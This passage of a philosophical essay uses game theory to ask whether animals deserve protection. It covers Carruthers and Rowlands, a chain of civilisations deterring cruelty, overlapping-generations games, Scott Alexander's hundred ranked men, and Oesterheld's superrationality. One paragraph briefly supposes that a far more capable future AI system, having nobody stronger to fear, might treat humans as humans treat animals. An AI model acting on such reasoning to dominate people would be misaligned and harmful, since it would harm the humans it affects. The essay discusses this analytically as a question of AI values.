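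Rowlands avoids this only because the people behind his veil don't know whose interests are their own, so their selfish choices are impartial. Real people do know, and a farmer who is certain that he isn't a hen loses nothing by ignoring what he would have chosen if he might have been one. He will be moved by Rowlands's argument only if he already wants rules that he could defend to everyone they affect, whatever their species. Binmore's version of the veil wouldn't help the hens either, because it allows people to choose only equilibria.

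### For the animal's sake

If the cat's protection depends on its owner's affection or on what the teenagers who burn it might later do to people, then the wrong done to the cat seems to depend on somebody else's interests. Most people would say that burning the cat is wrong because of what it does to the cat, and of the arguments considered here, only Rowlands's supports this view.

Carruthers replies by separating what a kind person thinks about from why kindness is a virtue. Someone who pulls the cat away from the teenagers does so because it is frightened and about to suffer, not to improve their own character or protect the next human victim. Rational agents would encourage this direct sympathy for the cat because it makes people treat one another better. Similarly, each of the friends who shared their luck gained from having a friend who didn't calculate.

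Boonin-Vail argues that this reply commits Carruthers to giving full standing to both infants and animals or to neither. Carruthers says that the standing of animals is an illusion that kind people naturally fall into. But he gives infants standing because rational agents benefit when everyone treats infants as mattering in themselves. According to Boonin-Vail, these agents would also benefit if everyone treated animals that way.

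Carruthers's agents give infants rights that the state must respect, whereas they only encourage an attitude towards animals. But he also insists that infants' rights are no weaker for their indirect origin. If that is true of infants, Cohen can say the same about any animal that people agree to protect. A protection can be complete, and people can owe it to the animal itself, even if they adopted it for their own reasons.

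This is the best answer to the objection, but it works only where people have such reasons. Under Carruthers's theory, strangling the dog is not cruel in the society without pets. A visitor who had grown up with dogs might cut the rope for the dog's sake, and Carruthers would say that the visitor had acted from a good motive. But he would also have to say that the villagers had done nothing wrong, even though the dog was in as much pain as it would have been in the visitor's country.

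## Does the prospect of meeting someone stronger protect the weak?

Hens in a closed barn have no power over the farmer. But someone may one day have as much power over humanity as people now have over hens. If that stronger party treated people the way people had treated animals, being kind to hens might be in people's interest.

### A chain of civilisations

Suppose civilisation B discovers a much weaker civilisation, A. If B shows restraint, both get 2. If B takes whatever it wants, B gets 3 and A gets 0. A can't retaliate, so B gains 1 by being cruel. But a still stronger civilisation, C, may later discover B and face the same choice, and D may later discover C. If none of them shows restraint, each gains 1 from the civilisation below it and loses 2 to the one above.

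They could instead follow a rule of treating each weaker party as it treated the party below it. Let r be the chance that B meets a stronger party, and s the chance that this party follows the rule. Cruelty to A gains B 1 now and costs it an expected 2rs later, so restraint pays if

1 ≤ 2rs, or equivalently rs ≥ 1/2.

For other payoffs, the condition is rs ≥ g/h. The ratio g/h is the same as for the two armies, but the harm that deters B comes from someone B has never met.

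C also has to find out what B did. If the chances that C exists, follows the rule and learns the truth are each 80 per cent, their product is 51 per cent, which is barely enough to deter B. Delay also weakens deterrence, so if B values each year at 99 per cent of the year before, even certain punishment more than 69 years away won't deter it.

The rule as stated isn't subgame-perfect. Suppose B was cruel to A. The rule tells C to be cruel to B, which gains C 1. D will then see that C was cruel and treat C the same way, which costs C 2. If C is likely enough to meet D for the rule to deter anyone, C does better by sparing B. B can work this out, so it has no reason to fear C. This is a problem for the argument that the parties should eventually settle on universal restraint because it is better for nearly everyone. That argument is often presented as if universal restraint under this rule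 and universal cruelty were the chain's only two equilibria.

Scoring had the same problem among the mercenary captains, and the remedy is similar. D should punish C only if C was cruel to a party in good standing. C can then punish B at no risk. The rule is subgame-perfect when r is at least 1/2 and everyone knows the whole history.

This repaired rule is still only one of many equilibria. In another, the first nine civilisations are all cruel, and the tenth and every later one show restraint. A rule that protects only some civilisations can also be as stable as the one that protects everybody. Suppose six in ten civilisations live on land and the rest in the sea. Land-dwellers spare other land-dwellers in good standing, and everyone mistreats sea-dwellers, which doesn't affect anyone's standing. Sea-dwellers gain nothing from restraint, so they are cruel to everyone. If the chance of meeting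 a stronger party is 0.9, a land-dweller has a 0.54 chance of meeting a stronger land-dweller, so it has reason to keep to the rule.

The parties may also fail to reach the best equilibrium. With r at 0.9, s has to be at least 0.56, so a civilisation that expects only half of stronger parties to follow the rule does better by being cruel. If the others reason the same way, no one starts following the rule.

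### Paying forward between generations

Economists have studied similar chains as overlapping-generations games, in which each player lives for a limited time and new players keep arriving. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, asked whether charity is altruism or "cooperative egoism". In a simple pension example, a worker gives up 1 unit so that a retired person gets 2, expecting the next generation to do the same for her. The retired person will never repay her, but if the worker refuses to pay, she could lose her own pension.

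Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves a folk theorem for such games. If players live long enough and their lives overlap for long enough, they can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome. The game continues after each player's last round, so punishers can also be rewarded after the offender has died, when the offender can't share the reward.

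The long overlaps in Kandori's model let players respond to one another many times. In the chain, B meets A once and C once, and A never has power over B, so restraint depends much more on what later parties know about earlier ones.

Limited knowledge can ruin this kind of cooperation. In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, Bhaskar (1998) found that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out transfers between generations in any equilibrium where players don't choose at random.

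The chain shows why this can happen. Suppose each civilisation can find out about only the last three meetings. The tenth knows what the seventh, eighth and ninth did, and the eleventh knows what the eighth, ninth and tenth did. The eleventh's treatment of the tenth can't depend on what the seventh did. The tenth therefore has the same incentives whatever the seventh did, and no reason to let the seventh's conduct affect how it treats the ninth. The same is true of every other civilisation, so they all ignore the oldest meeting they know about. Only two meetings then count, and the same reasoning eliminates the older of those, and then the last one.

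Bhaskar found that players can sustain transfers with little information if they choose at random. But if each player's preferences vary slightly, these equilibria disappear and no transfers occur. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise shows that cooperation is impossible in some games if newcomers can see only recent history.

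A well-designed record of past behaviour can help. Li and Lukyanov (2025) model people who meet one partner when young and another when old. Anyone who defects against a cooperator gets a stigma that their next partner can see. Defecting against a defector carries no stigma, so the record separates unprovoked offences from justified ones without a long history. This works because both partners make a choice in the same meeting. In the chain, the weaker party doesn't choose anything when it meets the stronger one, so to know whether B's cruelty to A was justified, C has to know how A treated someone else, perhaps thousands of years earlier.

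### A hundred men ranked by strength

So far, a stronger party has always been possible, but Scott Alexander's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* describes a society with a strongest member. Its hundred men are ranked from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, the strongest. When two men meet at random, the stronger can oppress the weaker at no risk to himself. A god enforces every agreement the men make, so nobody has to worry about cheating.

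Someone proposes a ban on oppression. Whether a man would gain from a ban that bound everybody depends on his rank and on how wasteful the oppression is. By Scott Alexander's rough count, Mr. 99 is the stronger man in 99 meetings out of 100. If he gains 1 each time and loses 100 when he meets Mr. 100, he ends up 1 worse off. He would therefore like to ban acts such as breaking someone's ribs to relieve a bad mood, which hurt the victim at least a hundred times as much as they please the attacker. Extending the count to other men gives these figures:

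| Man | Meetings as the stronger man | Meetings as the weaker man | Gains from a ban if the victim's loss, as a multiple of the oppressor's gain, is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. 25 | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |
| Mr. 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Mr. 90 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Mr. 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Mr. 100 | 100 | 0 | no multiple is enough |

Among a hundred selfish men ranked by strength, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, even an agreement to ban the most wasteful cruelties would fail, although ninety-nine of them have someone stronger to fear. Mr. 100 won't sign because he has nothing to gain. Mr. 99 fears only Mr. 100, so he would give up his own opportunities for nothing, and he won't sign either. Mr. 98 then gets no protection from anyone above him, and the same reasoning continues down to Mr. 2, who has no selfish reason to promise not to hit Mr. 1.

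The strongest man to sign always gives something up and gets nothing back, so no group of signatories can hold together. It doesn't help if each man promises to sign only if every stronger man does, because Mr. 100, the strongest, still refuses. Scott Alexander points out that this reasoning resembles the backward induction that undermines cooperation in a game with a known last round.

The chain of civilisations has the same weakness. If everyone knows which civilisation is the strongest, that civilisation has no reason to spare the second strongest. The second strongest then has no reason to spare the third, and the rule fails at every level.

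### Not knowing one's rank

Scott Alexander suggests that the men might reach an agreement if nobody knew how many of them there were. He imagines a planet of perfect game theorists who treat one another kindly until somebody takes a census, and then fall into total war.

Strong men might also lose some of their fights. Scott Alexander suggests making a man's chance of winning equal to his strength divided by the two men's combined strength, but doesn't work out the result. If a man's number measures his strength, Mr. 100 loses to Mr. 50 a third of the time and loses about 31 per cent of his fights overall. He gains from a general ban on any oppression that harms the victim more than about 2.3 times as much as it benefits the oppressor. Everyone below him gains too, so all hundred men have reason to agree to it. Coalitions could have a similar effect, because even a king has to worry about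 his subjects combining against him. But the powerful can also combine to oppress the weak more effectively.

Uncertainty about rank protects the weak only while it lasts, and each victory reduces it. Suppose a civilisation's strength is unrelated to when others meet it. If it has met n others, all weaker, and expects m more meetings, the chance that it will meet at least one stronger party is m/(n + 1 + m).

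| Weaker parties met so far | Chance of meeting a stronger one in the next meeting | Chance in the next ten meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |
| 50 | 2% | 16% |

With the chain's payoffs, restraint makes sense only if the chance of meeting someone stronger is at least 50 per cent, even if every stronger party follows the rule. A civilisation that has met one weaker party has good reason for restraint if it expects ten more meetings. After ten easy conquests, expecting ten more meetings is no longer enough. So the incentive is weakest for parties that have already shown they can conquer almost anyone.

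Civilisations might try to preserve the uncertainty by hiding their strength. But this would also make it harder for a stronger party to learn how they had treated others, and the chain relies on that knowledge.

### Would a stronger being care how we treated animals?

People who apply this argument to animals can point out that cheap eggs are worth little compared with avoiding life in a cage. If a stronger being could make people lose 1,000 times what they gain from keeping hens in cages, restraint would be the better choice whenever the chance of being punished for the cages exceeded one in 1,000.

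Such small chances are hard to rely on. A stronger being might also punish people for wasting land on hens, or admire ruthlessness. The incentive to treat hens well depends on how much safer it makes people. If the chance of punishment for cruelty is 3 in 1,000 and the chance of equally severe punishment for restraint is 2.5 in 1,000, the difference is too small to make restraint worthwhile.

The argument also has to explain why the stronger being would put hens and people in the same category. It might spare anyone who had spared creatures that feel pain, or it might consider only how people had treated beings that can do mathematics, beings at least a third as intelligent as themselves, or less advanced machines. People could follow any of the last three rules and still keep hens in cages. Each of these rules could be as stable as the rule about pain, just as the land-dwellers' rule was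 as stable as one that protected everybody.

If pain is the natural dividing line because it is what makes cruelty bad, then we already have a reason not to hurt hens, whether or not anyone stronger exists. If the stronger being doesn't already accept that reason, the chain gives it no reason to choose the category of beings that feel pain over the others.

Even a rule that covers all living creatures could leave many animals unprotected. If people should treat a creature as it treats weaker ones, cows would be fairly well protected, but cats, which torment mice, and hens, which eat worms, would not. The obvious remedy is to excuse creatures that can't understand the rule, much as the permanently inactive members of Vanderschraaf's community could never become guilty. This exception is sensible, but a stronger being would have to adopt it too.

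Some people use the argument to suggest that a future AI system far more capable than humans might treat humans as humans have treated animals. But humans have little reason to expect the system to follow that rule unless they can design its values well enough to ensure it does, and in that case they could make it care about humans directly.

Others hope that the system itself would spare people in case it later met something stronger. But like Mr. 100, it may have nobody to fear and good evidence of this. It would have more reason for restraint if it gave up almost nothing by sparing people, since that would lower g. Even then, it would have to think that a stronger party might exist, would learn what had happened to people and would care.

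### Restraint without punishment

So far, B has spared A because C might punish it otherwise. Another version of the argument doesn't need punishment. If B and C think in much the same way, B's decision to spare A is evidence that C will decide to spare B. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies it to civilisations that may never meet.

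In one of Oesterheld's examples, the donation ladder, the players form a long line. Each can take $2 or give the next player $5. They don't know their positions, they can't communicate, and nobody can reward or punish the person before them. But they all make decisions in similar ways, so a player who gives can expect that the previous player probably gave too.

Suppose the previous player makes the same choice as this one with probability 0.8. If this player gives, they can expect to receive 0.8 × $5 = $4. If they take the $2, they can expect 0.2 × $5 = $1 from the previous player, for a total of $3. So giving is better. In general, it is better when

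P(the other gives, if I give) − P(the other gives, if I take) > 2/5.

This is the same 0.40 as the discount factor required in the armies example. For the chain of civilisations, with its gain of 1 and loss of 2, the difference has to be more than 1/2. In the original version, C's willingness to punish would make its treatment of B depend on how B treats A. Here, C's decision doesn't depend on what B does to A, but B's choice gives B some evidence about what C is likely to do.

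C therefore doesn't need to find out how B treated A. Secret cruelty is as bad a sign as public cruelty, and, as Oesterheld notes, pretending to cooperate gains nothing, because it suggests that others are pretending too. No one has to sacrifice anything to punish B, either. This seems to solve the problem of the officer who can sell his prisoners' food unnoticed, but only with several further assumptions.

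B has to treat its own choice as evidence of something the choice doesn't cause. Under causal decision theory this is a mistake, because people should choose by what their acts cause, and B's restraint doesn't make C kinder. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test of such theories, and about 20 per cent took the other side. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory more convincing.

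Most game theorists reject this kind of reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) says that rational players don't cooperate in a single round because the conditions for rational cooperation are absent. He thinks this no more needs explaining away than the fact that strong swimmers drown when their feet are set in concrete. The argument for superrationality is good when the players are exact copies who are bound to choose alike, but it gets weaker as they become less similar. If the previous player on the ladder makes the same choice with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8, the difference is only 0.3, and taking the $2 is better.

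Superrationality also requires that the players know little about what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker tells a player how nearly all the other players will choose. The player's own choice then provides almost no further evidence about theirs, so the player does better by defecting. Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth usually know too much about one another for superrationality to matter much between them, so he applies it to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many similar thinkers whom we can never observe. Superrationality therefore offers little protection to the prisoners of an officer who already has a fair idea of how the enemy's officers behave.

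Giving can collapse here too if the players on the ladder know their positions. The first has no previous player and takes the $2. The second can predict this and does the same, and so on down the line. Oesterheld proposes that players commit themselves before they learn their positions, or act as they would have wanted to commit themselves. A player who accepts this reasoning will give even in first place. But a selfish player who already knows that nobody comes before them can keep the $2 and lose nothing, just as Mr. 100 can.

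Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument doesn't directly protect animals. Oesterheld says that superrational cooperators can safely exclude anyone who doesn't reason this way, because excluding them isn't evidence that other cooperators will exclude each other. A civilisation could therefore spare a primitive society of superrational thinkers and still keep hens in cages. It would have an indirect reason to help the hens if distant cooperators cared about animal suffering, since it would want those cooperators to respect its values in return.

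The same reasoning might support general norms. Civilisations that never meet could each ask which rules most others would accept. Respect for boundaries seems a plausible answer, since nearly everyone wants to be asked before others enter their territory or interfere with their bodies. Caging a hen clearly violates its boundaries, but the norm would protect the hen only if the civilisations agreed that its consent counts.

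Superrational cooperation can also make cruelty worse. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists who play a similar game in which the payoff is hours of torturing a slave instead of money. If their decisions are linked closely enough, each does best by cooperating, and the slaves suffer for longer than if the sadists had all defected.
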